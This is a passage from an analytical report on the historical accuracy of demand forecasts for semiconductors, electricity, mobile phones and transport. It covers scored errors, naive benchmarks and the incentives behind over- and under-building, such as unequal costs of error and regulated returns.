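| November 2001 | −31% | +6% | +21% | +21% |
| June 2002 | – | +3.1% | +23.2% | +20.9% |
| November 2002 | – | – | +19.8% | +21.7% |
| June 2003 | – | – | +10.1% | +16.8% |
| **Actual** | **−32%** | **+1.3%** | **+18.3%** | **+28%** |

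Sales in 2001 were $139 billion, so the first forecast was 1.79 times the actual figure, a log error of +0.58. A forecast of no change would have had a log error of +0.38. Assuming another year of 37% growth would have produced the largest error, +0.70.

The June 2001 forecast is harder to excuse because almost half the year was over. Companies sold $139 billion of chips in 2001, including $30.5 billion in each of the last two quarters, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002). That leaves about $78 billion for the first half. To limit the year's fall to the forecast 14%, companies would have had to sell about $97 billion in the second half, but they sold $61 billion. The SIA was counting on a strong recovery that had not begun. Kirk Pond, the head of Fairchild Semiconductor, who presented the forecast, had been through seven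 earlier downturns, according to Tech Monitor (2001). But many analysts thought the fall could exceed the record of 16.5% set in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Industry Expected to Rebound* (2001).

*Industry Association Predicts 20% Growth For Semiconductor Market* (Jusko, 2001) reports that Pond defended the longer-term forecast by saying that sales would still grow almost 14% a year between 1999 and 2004, to $283 billion. Sales in 2004 were $213 billion, after growing about 7% a year. He had assumed that the boom was a temporary departure from a trend that would soon resume, but the trend was slower than he thought.

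The SIA did better in November 2001. Its three-year forecast, reported in Vision Systems Design's *SIA forecasts chip market to total $218 billion in 2004* (2001), was only 2% too high, although its forecasts for 2002 and 2003 were 7% and 9% too high. A year later, the association predicted that sales would grow 19.8% in 2003, close to the actual 18.3%. It then made that forecast much less accurate by cutting it to 10.1%, citing weak corporate spending and the war in Iraq (Vision Systems Design, 2003).

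CIOL's *Global chip sales to recover in 2002* (2002) blamed the slump on the weak economy and on chip companies that had built up inventory because they expected too much growth, particularly in telecoms. This fits their customers' mistakes, such as Nokia's overestimate of phone sales in 2001.

Chipmakers had also bought a record $47.7 billion of manufacturing equipment in 2000, equal to nearly a quarter of their sales. In August 2001, Vision Systems Design's *SEMI posts 40% decline in worldwide equipment shipments* (2001) described a survey in which equipment suppliers expected their sales to fall 35% that year, while many analysts expected 25–30%. The suppliers were presumably more pessimistic because they were already losing orders. But they too expected sales to grow again in 2002, by 12%.

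### The slump that began in 1996

The industry had also overestimated growth five years earlier, after first underestimating it. In 1994 the SIA forecast growth of 15% for 1995, but sales rose about 42%. In November 1995, The Spokesman-Review's *Computer Chip Growth To Slow In '96* (1995) reported that WSTS expected sales to grow 26% in 1996, to $185 billion, and to reach $262 billion by 1998. The chairman of the chipmaker Analog Devices promised "uninterrupted growth through 1998". Siemens, Motorola and others were spending billions of dollars on plants because they expected the market to grow more than 20% a year.

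By mid-1996, the Semiconductor Industry Association had cut its forecast for the year to 6.7% growth, according to Tech Monitor. Sales instead fell 8.6%, to about $132 billion, which made the forecast before the cut 40% too high. *Global Semiconductor Sales to Decline 1.8% in 1998* (RF Globalnet, June 1998) reported that World Semiconductor Trade Statistics expected sales of $135 billion that year, about half what it had predicted in 1995.

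This slump began with falling prices. The research firm Dataquest, quoted in *DRAM market down* (2002), found that revenue from DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, fell nearly 40% in 1996, while revenue from all other chips grew 6%. An analyst quoted by Semiconductor Digest said that chipmakers had bought so much equipment in late 1995 and early 1996 that capacity exceeded real demand. Once there was enough capacity, customers' large stocks and the high memory prices disappeared. Companies that believed the forecast had built the factories that brought prices down, which helped make the forecast wrong.

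In June 2001 the SIA said that chipmakers had waited 12 quarters to cut capacity after the 1996 slump began, but had started within two quarters this time. The slow response is believable because a company saves little by closing a factory it has already paid for. But companies can stop ordering equipment long before they close factories, and Dataquest had expected equipment shipments to fall from early 1996 until late 1997. The SIA was also using the comparison to support its forecast of a quick recovery in 2001. Sales fell almost four times as far in 2001 as in 1996 and barely grew the next year, so cutting capacity sooner did not bring the recovery the SIA expected.

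### Intel and the iPhone

Intel, then the world's leading chipmaker, by contrast underestimated demand in the mid-2000s. Shortly after it won Apple's Mac business, Apple asked it about a chip for what became the iPhone. Apple would pay only a certain price, which was below Intel's forecast of the chip's cost. Paul Otellini told The Atlantic in his last month as Intel's chief executive that "the forecasted cost was wrong and the volume was 100x what anyone thought" (May 16, 2013, according to eWeek; text reproduced in MacSurfer's *Paul Otellini's Intel*).

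Taken literally, Otellini's remark implies a forecast ratio of 0.01 and a log error of −4.6, close to those for AT&T's mobile phone forecast. But he was speaking from memory and gave no original figure or target year. He was also unsure whether to say Intel had turned the business down or failed to win it. The interview is good evidence that Intel greatly underestimated the iPhone, but it lacks the details needed to score a forecast.

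The cost forecast probably mattered more to Intel's decision than the volume forecast. If the cost forecast had been right, Intel would have lost money on every chip, and selling a hundred times as many would have multiplied the loss by a hundred. Otellini said it was not a deal Intel could "make up on volume".

Intel had a suitable design, at least according to Stratechery's *Paul Otellini's Intel*, which argues that the chip must have been XScale. XScale was an Intel chip based on designs from the British company ARM, and it used much less power than Intel's PC processors. Otellini had also seen the wider trend. In 2005 he drew a chart for his managers showing that computing was heading for a billion devices a year at about $100 each, and told them that Intel would need to sell chips for $10. He thought the company had accepted this only about two years before the interview.

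An error like this is harder to see than the overcapacity of 2001 because it leaves no factories idle. Intel earned $11 billion in 2012, and its accounts showed little sign of the business it had missed.

### The shortage of 2020–22

Forecasters were almost exactly right about total chip sales in 2020, but partly by luck. In December 2019, WSTS (2019) expected growth of 5.9%. Jewell (2021), in *Semiconductors up 6.5% in 2020, >10% in 2021*, reports that forecasters cut their figures sharply when the pandemic spread, and some predicted a double-digit fall, but sales grew 6.5%. Jewell's own February forecast, made before he knew about the pandemic, was closer than his November one.

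The total did not reflect large changes in what customers were buying. PC shipments rose 11% as people began working from home, while smartphone shipments fell 11% and production of cars and light trucks fell 17%. When carmakers cut production in early 2020, chipmakers switched capacity to other products. Carmakers could not get enough chips when their sales recovered.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) summarized answers from more than 150 companies. The median stock of the chips buyers found hardest to get fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Median demand for the chips buyers highlighted rose by as much as 17% over the same period. Respondents said that demand had exceeded the original forecasts and that the main constraint was a lack of factory capacity.

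Chip demand grew 17% over two years, or only about 8% a year, but that was enough to cause a shortage. Factories had run at more than 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, and a factory at 90% can increase output by at most 11%. Fires, winter storms and pandemic closures also reduced supply, so planners were not wholly to blame. The US Commerce Department had a reason to emphasize the lack of factories, because it was asking Congress for $52 billion to support chip production in the United States.

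Forecasters underestimated the chip boom of 2021. Eleven forecasts of that year's sales growth ranged from 4.1% to 18%, with five between 11% and 12%. Sales rose 26.2%, according to *Future Horizons wins SI best 2021 forecast award* (2022). The closest forecast, 18%, came from Future Horizons, a consultancy that Jewell had called "eternally optimistic" a year earlier. A forecaster who is always optimistic will come closest in any boom, so one win is weak evidence of skill.

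Chipmakers responded by building more capacity. The SIA expected them to invest close to $150 billion in 2021 and more in 2022, compared with a previous record of $115 billion. But part of the demand was temporary. Buyers who wanted to rebuild their stock from five days' supply to 40 would have to make a one-time purchase of an extra 35 days' supply, or almost 10% of a year's use.

Forecasts of growth in global semiconductor sales for 2022 ranged from 9%, from WSTS, to 15%. Sales grew 3.2%, and fourth-quarter sales were 14.7% lower than a year earlier, according to Digital TV News' *Global semiconductor sales grew 3.2% in 2022 despite H2 slowdown*. Annual sales then fell 8.2% in 2023 (SIA, 2024). The first of the new capacity was due to open in the second half of 2022, as sales were falling.

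### How accuracy changes with the horizon

*Human Vs. Machines* (Steinmeister and Pauly, 2024) compared WSTS experts' one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 110 product categories with those of simple statistical models between 2018 and 2023. In the version published a year later, Steinmeister and Pauly wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic evaluation. When the models used data only up to the previous quarter, even the best model's average percentage error was 9% larger than the experts'. With sales for the first month of the quarter added, the best model's error was 39% smaller than the experts'.

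The experts meet about halfway through the quarter, so they probably know their own companies' sales for the first month but not yet the industry total. A fair comparison therefore lies somewhere between the two tests. Either way, knowing about orders and contracts gave the experts at most a small advantage over a simple rule.

The sources already cited and a few others give enough figures to compare one-year-ahead forecasts for nine years. The forecasts come from the SIA or WSTS, except the one for 2021, which is the middle of the largest cluster in Jewell's list.

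| Year | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Log error of forecast | Log error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 15% | about 42% | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| 1996 | 26% | −8.6% | +0.34 | +0.09 |
| 2001 | 22% | −32% | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| 2002 | 6% | 1.3% | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| 2003 | 19.8% | 18.3% | +0.01 | −0.17 |
| 2004 | about 19% | 28% | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| 2020 | 5.9% | 6.5% | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| 2021 | 11.5% | 26.2% | −0.12 | −0.23 |
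| 2022 | 9% | 3.2% | +0.05 | −0.03 |

The press writes more about booms and slumps, so these years are not a random sample. Five of the forecasts were too high and four were too low. All of them predicted growth, so they were too low in the strongest years and much too high in the two years when sales fell. Their average error, ignoring direction, was 0.16, hardly better than the 0.18 for a forecast of no change.

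A company deciding whether to build a factory needs a longer-range forecast. The table below shows seven forecasts made two to four years ahead. Two of the outcomes are the SIA's own estimates from the middle of the target year.

| Forecast made | For | Forecast, $ billion | Outcome, $ billion | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1995 | 1998 | 262 | about 135 | 1.9 | +0.66 |
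| Mid-1996 | 1999 | 235 | 149 | 1.6 | +0.45 |
| Late 2000 | 2003 | 319 | 166 | 1.9 | +0.65 |
| June 2001 | 2004 | 283 | 213 | 1.3 | +0.28 |
| November 2001 | 2004 | 218 | 213 | 1.02 | +0.02 |
| November 2004 | 2007 | 259 | about 252 | 1.03 | +0.03 |
| June 2016 | 2018 | about 345 | about 469 | 0.7 | −0.31 |

The two worst forecasts, from 1995 and 2000, each followed a year of about 40% sales growth. An error of 0.65 over three years is about 0.22 a year, roughly seven times the annual error in US utilities' 1977 forecasts. The forecast that was much too low was made during a weak period, in June 2016, when WSTS expected sales to fall 2.4% that year and then grow about 2% a year, according to SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease in April* (2016). In these three cases, forecasters seem to have assumed that current conditions would last.

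Longer-range forecasts were not always less accurate. In 2004 the SIA forecast sales of $259 billion for 2007 (Singer, 2004, *Chip Sales Slowdown Seen Ahead*). It later expected 10% growth in 2007, which would have brought sales to about $272 billion. In June 2007 it cut that forecast to $252 billion, which was closer to the 2004 figure. Patrizio (2007) explained in *Soft Sales, Prices Hurt Chips Forecasts* that prices had fallen sharply, while unit sales were much less disappointing.

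Partly because revenue depends on prices, an error in forecast revenue doesn't translate directly into idle factories. The area of silicon wafers chipmakers use is more relevant to factory planning and may be easier to forecast. The economist Duncan Meldrum tested his own model in *The ESF Model* (Meldrum, 2018) and reported an average absolute error of only 2.6% eight quarters ahead, across 16 forecasts. He calls this a cumulative error, so misses in opposite directions may partly have cancelled out. The forecasts also date from 2012 onwards, a calm period with nothing like the 2001 slump. Meldrum argued that the industry was maturing and that new technology no longer caused sudden jumps in demand for wafers. If he was right, his results are a poor guide to how well planners would forecast demand for a new general-purpose technology.

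None of these scores directly measures how good the decisions to build were, because companies seldom publish the demand estimate behind a particular factory. The best available substitute is the timing of their spending. Chipmakers bought heavily in late 1995, set a record for equipment purchases in 2000 and another for total investment in 2021, and each time sales fell within about two years. Some of that capacity became useful later, but industry sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2004, so a company that had built for 2001 had to wait about three years for the market to recover.

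## Do incumbents systematically forecast too much or too little?

Electricity, internet traffic, mobile phones and chips together have enough dated forecasts to compare incumbents across industries. For each forecaster, the table below uses the earliest forecast in each decade that has a figure and an outcome at least two years later. If a forecast covered several years, the table uses the last year. It leaves out consultants, journalists and official bodies because they don't build capacity, and it treats WSTS and the SIA as one forecaster because they often published the same figures. NERC's growth forecasts for 1980 and 1990 come from NREL.

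| Forecaster | Made | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Public Power Association | 1960 | 20 | 4,600 billion kWh | 2,000–2,400 billion | 1.9–2.3 | +0.65 to +0.83 |
| NERC | 1977 | 10 | 5.7% growth a year | 2–3% | 1.3–1.4 | +0.26 to +0.36 |
| NERC | 1980 | 10 | 4.0% growth a year | 2–3% | 1.1–1.2 | +0.10 to +0.19 |
| NERC | 1990 | 10 | 2.0% growth a year | about 3% | 0.9 | −0.10 |
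| NERC | 2000 | 10 | 1.9% growth a year | 0.85% | 1.11 | +0.10 |
| Twelve western US utilities | 2003–07 | 7–11 | 0.6–2.6% growth a year | about 0% | 1.08 (total energy) | +0.07 |
| WorldCom and others (100-day claim) | 1997–2000 | 3 | Internet traffic up 1,980-fold | 8-fold | 247 | +5.5 |
| AT&T or McKinsey | about 1983 | 17 | 0.9 million US mobile subscribers | 109 million | 0.008 | −4.8 |
| Telephone and Data Systems | 1984 | 16 | 2 million US mobile subscribers | 109 million | 0.02 | −4.0 |
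| GTE | early 1990s | about 9 | 40 million US mobile subscribers | 109 million | 0.37 | −1.0 |
| Motorola | 1991–92 | 8–9 | 100 million mobile subscribers worldwide | 740 million | 0.14 | −2.0 |
| AT&T | 1995 | 5 | 300 million mobile subscribers worldwide | 740 million | 0.41 | −0.90 |
| Ericsson | 1995 | 5 | 350 million mobile subscribers worldwide | 740 million | 0.47 | −0.75 |
| Cisco | 2010 | 4 | 3.6 exabytes of mobile data a month | 2.5 | 1.44 | +0.36 |
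| Ericsson | 2019 | 5 | 131 exabytes of mobile data a month | 120–160 | 0.8–1.1 | −0.20 to +0.09 |
| WSTS | 1995 | 3 | $262 billion of chips | about $135 billion | 1.9 | +0.66 |
| SIA | 2000 | 3 | $319 billion of chips | $166 billion | 1.9 | +0.65 |
| WSTS | 2016 | 2 | $345 billion of chips | about $469 billion | 0.7 | −0.31 |

Nine forecasts were too high and eight were too low. Ericsson's 2019 forecast could count as either, depending on whether mobile traffic includes home broadband. Adding official bodies barely changes the balance. The United Nations' forecast of electricity demand in 2000 was too high, and the ITU's 2015 estimate of mobile traffic in 2020 was slightly too high. The ITU's 1995 forecast of mobile subscribers was too low, and the Federal Power Commission's 1960 forecast was too close to classify as high or low.

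Whether incumbents forecast too much or too little depends mainly on the industry. Five of the six electricity forecasts were too high, and all six forecasts of mobile subscribers were too low.

The average error of these 18 forecasts means very little. If we use the midpoint of each range in the table, the average log error is −0.30, equivalent to a forecast about a quarter too low. Without the two mobile forecasts from the early 1980s, it is +0.21, or nearly a quarter too high. The median is about zero. Nine of the 17 clear cases were over-forecasts, which would be consistent with a true share from 28% to 77% even if the cases were independent random draws. They are far from independent, since NERC made four of the forecasts and six others missed the same boom in mobile phones.

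These forecasts are also not a random sample. People still repeat AT&T's forecast of 900,000 because it was so wrong, and Kelly was deliberately collecting mistakes. Some of the better forecasts are missing because they are hard to score. Global Crossing's roughly correct assumption about traffic has no clear end date, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council published ranges, most of which contained the outcome. The sample also leans toward technologies that succeeded. Video telephones never found many customers, so nobody kept a table of how many the telephone companies had expected.

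The count also depends on whether the twelve western utilities share a row. Energy use grew more slowly than forecast at eleven of them. If each had its own row, the count would be 19 forecasts that were too high and nine that were too low.

Research on transport forecasts has already run into the problem of small samples. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) reports that almost all earlier studies, which covered few projects, had found a strong tendency to overestimate traffic. In its own sample, which was 10 to 20 times larger, the tendency appeared for railways but not for roads.

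### Too low early, too high later

In a popular reading of these histories, planners underestimate a new technology, then overestimate it once they are used to fast growth. Electricity fits this pattern fairly well, since most known US forecasts from before 1960 were too low and many from the next two decades were much too high. Mobile phones fit too. The industry was too cautious for a decade, then Nokia overestimated sales for 2001. Carriers then underestimated smartphone traffic, and Cisco overestimated it a few years later. The chip forecasts of 1995 and 2000 each followed a year of about 40% growth.

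The internet doesn't fit this pattern, because the growth behind the 100-day claim had lasted only two years. Telephone companies were too optimistic about video telephones before they had any customers. Forecasts of mobile subscribers were still far too low in 1995, after more than a decade of rapid growth in the United States. NERC's forecast was too low in 1990, even though electricity was not a new technology.

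Forecasters might be better described as slow to accept a change in growth. When traffic fell during the oil crises of the 1970s, for example, Danish road planners adjusted their models to match. Traffic boomed again in the 1980s, and the inaccuracy of their forecasts rose from 3% to 55% in about ten years, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. Similarly, a study of about 1,300 road projects published by the National Academies found that forecasters seemed to assume the economy would stay as it was in the year they made the forecast, so forecasts from years of high unemployment were more likely to be too low.

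This explains the electricity and chip forecasts better than the idea of early and late stages does, but it can't explain the mobile forecasts of 1995, which assumed a slowdown that had not begun.

Either version is hard to use in advance. US electricity generation grew 30-fold between 1902 and 1940, so a planner in 1940 who knew about the danger of long runs of growth might well have cut the forecast. But forecasts stayed too low for another twenty years.

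### Threats and opportunities

Another idea is that incumbents underestimate technologies that threaten their business and overestimate those that would enlarge it. The usual examples of underestimating a threat are AT&T's early mobile forecast and Intel's view of the iPhone. AT&T made its money from wired telephones, and Intel from PC processors that sold for far more than a phone chip.

But companies that stood to gain from mobile phones underestimated demand too. In 1995 Motorola, which sold both phones and networks, expected even fewer subscribers than AT&T did. By then AT&T had bought McCaw's company, so it was in the mobile business itself. GTE and Telephone and Data Systems had wired networks to protect, but they were also building mobile ones. AT&T's forecast from about 1983 is therefore the only one in the table where the technology clearly threatened the forecaster, and even then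 AT&T had been asking for mobile spectrum for decades.

In the other 17 rows, the forecasters stood to gain from growth. Nine of those forecasts were too high and seven too low, which only weakly supports the idea that incumbents exaggerate their opportunities. Power companies' doubts about farms are another case against it, because farms were new customers.

### Longer horizons

Errors do grow with the horizon when one forecaster predicts the same thing repeatedly. The clearest evidence is in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), in which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency, checked its own projections. For electricity sales, the standard deviation of the errors (a measure of their spread) was 1.6% one year after the first projected year, 4.6% after five years, 8.6% after ten and 12.3% after fifteen. Errors can also grow within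 a single edition. The projections published in 2003 were 1.5% too low for their first year and 17.4% too high for 2013, according to a later EIA table.

Chip forecasts are an exception. The SIA's one-year forecast for 2001, made just before a slump, was much further off than the three-year forecast it made during the slump.

Across industries, forecast error depends more on how fast demand is growing than on how far ahead planners are forecasting. The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days was much further off after three years than any of NERC's forecasts were after ten.

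Forecasts don't consistently become too high or too low at longer horizons either. EIA's projections of electricity sales tended to become too high as the horizon lengthened. For roads, the National Academies found that actual traffic was about 1% higher relative to the forecast for each additional year between the forecast and the opening.

### Larger and less selective records

The table of 18 forecasts needs checking against records that include every forecast, not just the memorable ones. EIA's record comes closest, with all the main projections from 29 annual editions and about 400 comparisons for electricity sales. The average error for electricity sales was 7.4%, and 70.5% of the projections were too high.

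How biased the projections look depends heavily on the last year included. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review, 2014* compared projections with sales up to 2013 and found an average error of 4.9%, with only 53.8% of projections too high. The result above differs because it includes eight more years of weak growth. The comparisons also overlap, so one period of flat sales can make many older editions too high at once, and 400 comparisons provide much less evidence than 400 independent forecasts would.

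Projections for particular sources of power were more one-sided. Since 2007 EIA has overestimated coal-fired generation in nearly every projection and usually underestimated wind and solar. As EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains, the main projection assumes that current laws stay the same and tax credits expire on schedule, but the government repeatedly extended the credits for wind and solar. Part of the error therefore comes from these assumptions rather than from a mistaken belief about what would happen.

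The same review shows large errors that tax credits do not explain. Shale drilling improved so quickly that gas production in some years exceeded even the projection that assumed abundant supply and faster technical progress. The agency overestimated total energy use and underestimated several new sources of energy.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mainly rich countries, has a similar record on solar power. A journal study of all its annual outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but that most projections of renewable power were too low, especially for solar. Auke Hoekstra, an engineer at Eindhoven University of Technology, had already charted the solar projections in the outlooks from 13 of 16 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate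 Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017). In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey found it odd that the chart showed the IEA raising its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projecting that annual installations would stay roughly flat. Motorola had revised its mobile forecasts in much the same way.

In 2000 the IEA also projected 30 gigawatts of wind power worldwide by 2010, which was too low by a factor of seven (a log error of about −1.9). That projection comes from CleanTechnica's *Clean Energy Growth Projections Soooooo Off Back in 2000* (2012), which reprinted a renewable-energy advocate's list of failed projections, so the example has the same selection problem as Kelly's list. Hoekstra's chart and the journal study are better evidence because they cover most or all of the outlooks.

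The IEA's outlooks are scenarios based on stated policies, which may excuse some of the error. But its short-term forecasts were also too cautious. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reported that the agency had raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in six months.

Neither agency sells power, so neither had sales to lose to wind and solar. Evidently, forecasters can underestimate a new technology for years even when they have no business to protect.

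Studies of large infrastructure projects compare the forecast available when someone decided to build with traffic after opening. Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. Rail forecasts were too high by an average of 106%, or 65% if two German railways they excluded as statistical outliers are counted. They found no improvement in accuracy over the 30 years.

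| Record | Sample | Size of errors | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, US electricity sales | about 400 comparisons | 7.4% on average | 70.5% too high |
| EIA, US coal-fired generation | editions since 2007 | 48.8% on average | 97.8% too high |
| EIA, US wind generation | editions since 2007 | 29.4% on average | about 84% too low |
| EIA, US solar generation | editions since 2007 | 46.2% on average | about 80% too low |
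| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, rail | 25 projects | 84% of projects off by more than 20% | forecasts 106% too high on average |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, roads | 183 projects | 50% of projects off by more than 20% | forecasts 8.7% too low on average |
| National Academies, roads | about 1,300 projects | 17% on average | traffic about 6% below forecast |

The two road studies differ on whether forecasts were too high or too low. Many forecasts in the larger study date from 2005 or later, so the recession reduced traffic on roads that had just opened. Among projects that opened in the 1990s, traffic was 15% higher than forecast. Neither sample is random, because researchers had to use whatever forecasts the road agencies had kept.

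Rail is the only one of these transport records with a large and lasting bias, and that bias fits the idea that people overestimate demand for what they want to build. US utilities have also tended to overestimate demand recently. ILSR's *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts* cites an RMI survey in which ten-year forecasts of peak demand were 12% too high on average. Both organizations campaign against overbuilding by utilities, but the figure is consistent with the results for the twelve western utilities.

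### Did planners beat simple rules?

For several of these forecasts, the table compares the planners' log errors with those of two naive rules, "no change" and "earlier growth continues". The second rule assumes growth of 7% a year for NERC in 1977 and 3% in 2000.

| Forecast | Planners | No change | Earlier growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, 1977 for 1987 | +0.26 to +0.36 | −0.20 to −0.30 | +0.38 to +0.48 |
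| NERC, 2000 for 2010 | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Five forecasts of mobile subscribers, 1995 for 2000 | −0.75 to −1.31 | −2.2 | −0.24 |
| Cisco, 2010 for 2014 | +0.36 | about −3.3 | about +1.5 |

In every row, the planners' forecasts fall between the two rules. They expected growth to continue but slow, which worked for Cisco but not for the mobile forecasters of 1995. Electricity growth slowed so much that "no change" did about as well as NERC's forecasts or slightly better, and it beat those of most of the twelve western utilities.

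Chip forecasters did worse over the horizons that matter for building factories. For the seven forecasts made two to four years ahead, the average log error, ignoring direction, was 0.34. Assuming no change in sales from the latest full or nearly complete year would have given an error of 0.18. Four of the seven forecasts were made just before or during the slumps of 1996 and 2001, which favored the no-change assumption, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary times. One year ahead, the forecasters and the no-change assumption were about equally accurate.

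The best large-sample evidence for detailed forecasting methods comes from road planning. In the National Academies study, forecasts from regional travel models had an average error of 16.9%, compared with 22.2% for forecasts extrapolated from past traffic counts. The study didn't assign methods at random, so the models may have been used on easier projects.

Simple rules can also fail badly. In 1972 the US Department of the Interior assumed that national energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. It forecast 201 exajoules for 2000, but the country used 105, according to Berkeley Lab. A new product may also have too little history for a simple rule to be useful. When AT&T made its mobile forecast in the early 1980s, US commercial service had barely begun, so there was no growth rate to extend, and assuming "no change" would have meant forecasting almost no subscribers.

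## What pushes planners' forecasts too high or too low?

Planners sometimes misjudge demand, but they can also have good reasons to build more or less capacity than they expect to need. The usual reason is that building too little seldom costs the same as building too much.

### Unequal costs of error

Operations researchers study this choice with the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many customers will come. *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging* (Van Mieghem, 2003) reviews how the rule applies to factories.

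Let Cu be the cost of having one unit of capacity too few, usually lost profit, and Co the cost of having one too many. Suppose a planner has settled on K units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves Cu if demand exceeds K and wastes Co if it doesn't, so it is worth adding as long as

Cu × P(demand > K) > Co × P(demand ≤ K)

The planner should stop when the two sides are equal, which happens when

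P(demand ≤ K) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

If the two costs are equal, the right-hand side is one half and the best capacity is the median forecast. Otherwise, the best capacity can be far from the median. For example, suppose a planner believes that demand is lognormal with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of outcomes between 61 and 165.

- If shortage costs three times as much as excess, the target probability is 0.75 and the best capacity is 100 × e^(0.5 × 0.674) ≈ 140.
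- If excess costs three times as much as shortage, the target probability is 0.25 and the best capacity is 100 × e^(−0.5 × 0.674) ≈ 71.

The same unbiased forecast leads to two plans, one almost twice as large as the other. If the larger plan were scored as a forecast, it would be too high three times out of four, with a median log error of +0.34. A planner who publishes a mean will also usually look too high, because a few very high outcomes pull the mean of this distribution up to 113.

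Some idle capacity is also deliberate. Van Mieghem worked through the case of a disk-drive maker whose two products have separate assembly lines but share an expensive testing facility. The company expects to sell 300,000 of each. Its best plan is to build assembly capacity for 350,000 of each but testing capacity for only 600,000 in total. At least 100,000 units of assembly capacity will then stand idle whatever customers buy. The company builds the extra assembly capacity because it is cheap and nobody knows which product will sell better.

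US utilities used similar reasoning in the 1970s to argue for larger reserves. EPRI Journal's *Planning for Uncertainty* (1978) described a model from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities had founded, and four of its members. For each reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand, the model averaged a utility's costs for plants, fuel and outages over many possible paths of demand. Costs rose more steeply when the margin was too low than when it was too high, because a utility short of capacity had to burn expensive fuel or cut customers off. The cheapest margin was 24% for one hypothetical utility and nearly 40% for another.

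The advice was badly timed. According to Hemphill (1984), the US reserve margin reached a record 57% in 1982, or 39% without the capacity that was unavailable at the peak. Large plants took up to 12 years to complete, so utilities must have started building much of this surplus before 1978. Planners could not have foreseen the surplus from the model, because they supplied its probabilities of high and low demand. If all the demand paths are too high, a bigger reserve adds to the surplus.

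A more recent estimate suggests that caution about shortages adds only a little capacity. Pfeifenberger, Newell and Spees (2014) calculated for the Texas regulator that the economically optimal reserve margin was 10.2%, while the usual standard, a shortage on one day in ten years, required 14.1%. Brattle's *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* found that this standard rests mostly on what customers are used to. Meeting it takes about 3.5% more capacity than the optimum, which is too little to explain an error of 30–40%, like NERC's in 1977. Utilities also add the reserve after forecasting load, so it shouldn't affect the load forecast unless someone has padded the forecast too.

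Suppliers of chipmaking equipment lean the other way, toward caution. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003) studied one supplier that had to decide when to start building machines its customer had forecast but not yet ordered. From the supplier's starting dates, they inferred that it treated storing a finished machine as about three times as costly as delivering late, and a cancellation as about twice as costly as delivering late. This assumes that the supplier weighed the risks correctly, but it would have behaved the same way if it was too suspicious of its customer.

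### Regulated returns

Private US utilities recover their operating costs and earn their profit as a percentage return, set by the regulator, on the plants and lines they own. In an example from a working paper, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), a utility with $10 billion of capital and an allowed return of 8% collects $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. If those investors would have accepted 7%, $100 million of that is surplus, and every further $1 billion of capital adds $10 million a year to the surplus. The economists Averch and Johnson argued in 1962 that utilities under this system would use more capital than they needed. Utilities have to persuade the regulator that a new plant is necessary, and a high load forecast would help them do so.

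The evidence for this effect is mixed. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies from the 1970s that found too much capital, but reviewers later judged the evidence quite weak. The best recent support comes from the published version of the working paper, *Rate of return regulation revisited*, in which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) found that each additional percentage point of return on equity was associated with 2–4% more capital. They had earlier estimated that allowed returns exceeded the cost of equity by one to five points, which would imply 2–20% more capital if the relationship holds over that whole range.

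However, the working paper found that more of the extra electricity investment went into local distribution lines than into power plants, and distribution spending presumably depends less on forecasts of total load. It also called the distortion to investment "largely second order" for customers, because most of the excess cost came from the high returns themselves. Permitting barriers and other problems discourage utilities from building.

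Older evidence even points the other way. Lyon and Wilson found that state regulation was associated with slower investment between 1902 and 1937, according to a summary in Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*.

The incentive disappears if the allowed return falls to the cost of capital, and reverses if the return falls further. A regulator can also refuse to let a utility charge customers for a plant they don't need. However, *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* (Douglas, Garrett and Rhine, 2009) showed that in theory such refusals can sometimes make overbuilding worse.

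Regulated returns can't explain the worst case in the electricity record, the Washington Public Power Supply System, because it belonged to public utilities, which had no shareholders to reward. Regulated returns also can't explain NERC's low forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s, when most utilities still earned them.

### Double ordering and the bullwhip effect

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to swing more at each step away from the final customer. It can happen even when customers don't exaggerate their orders, because they adjust their stocks.

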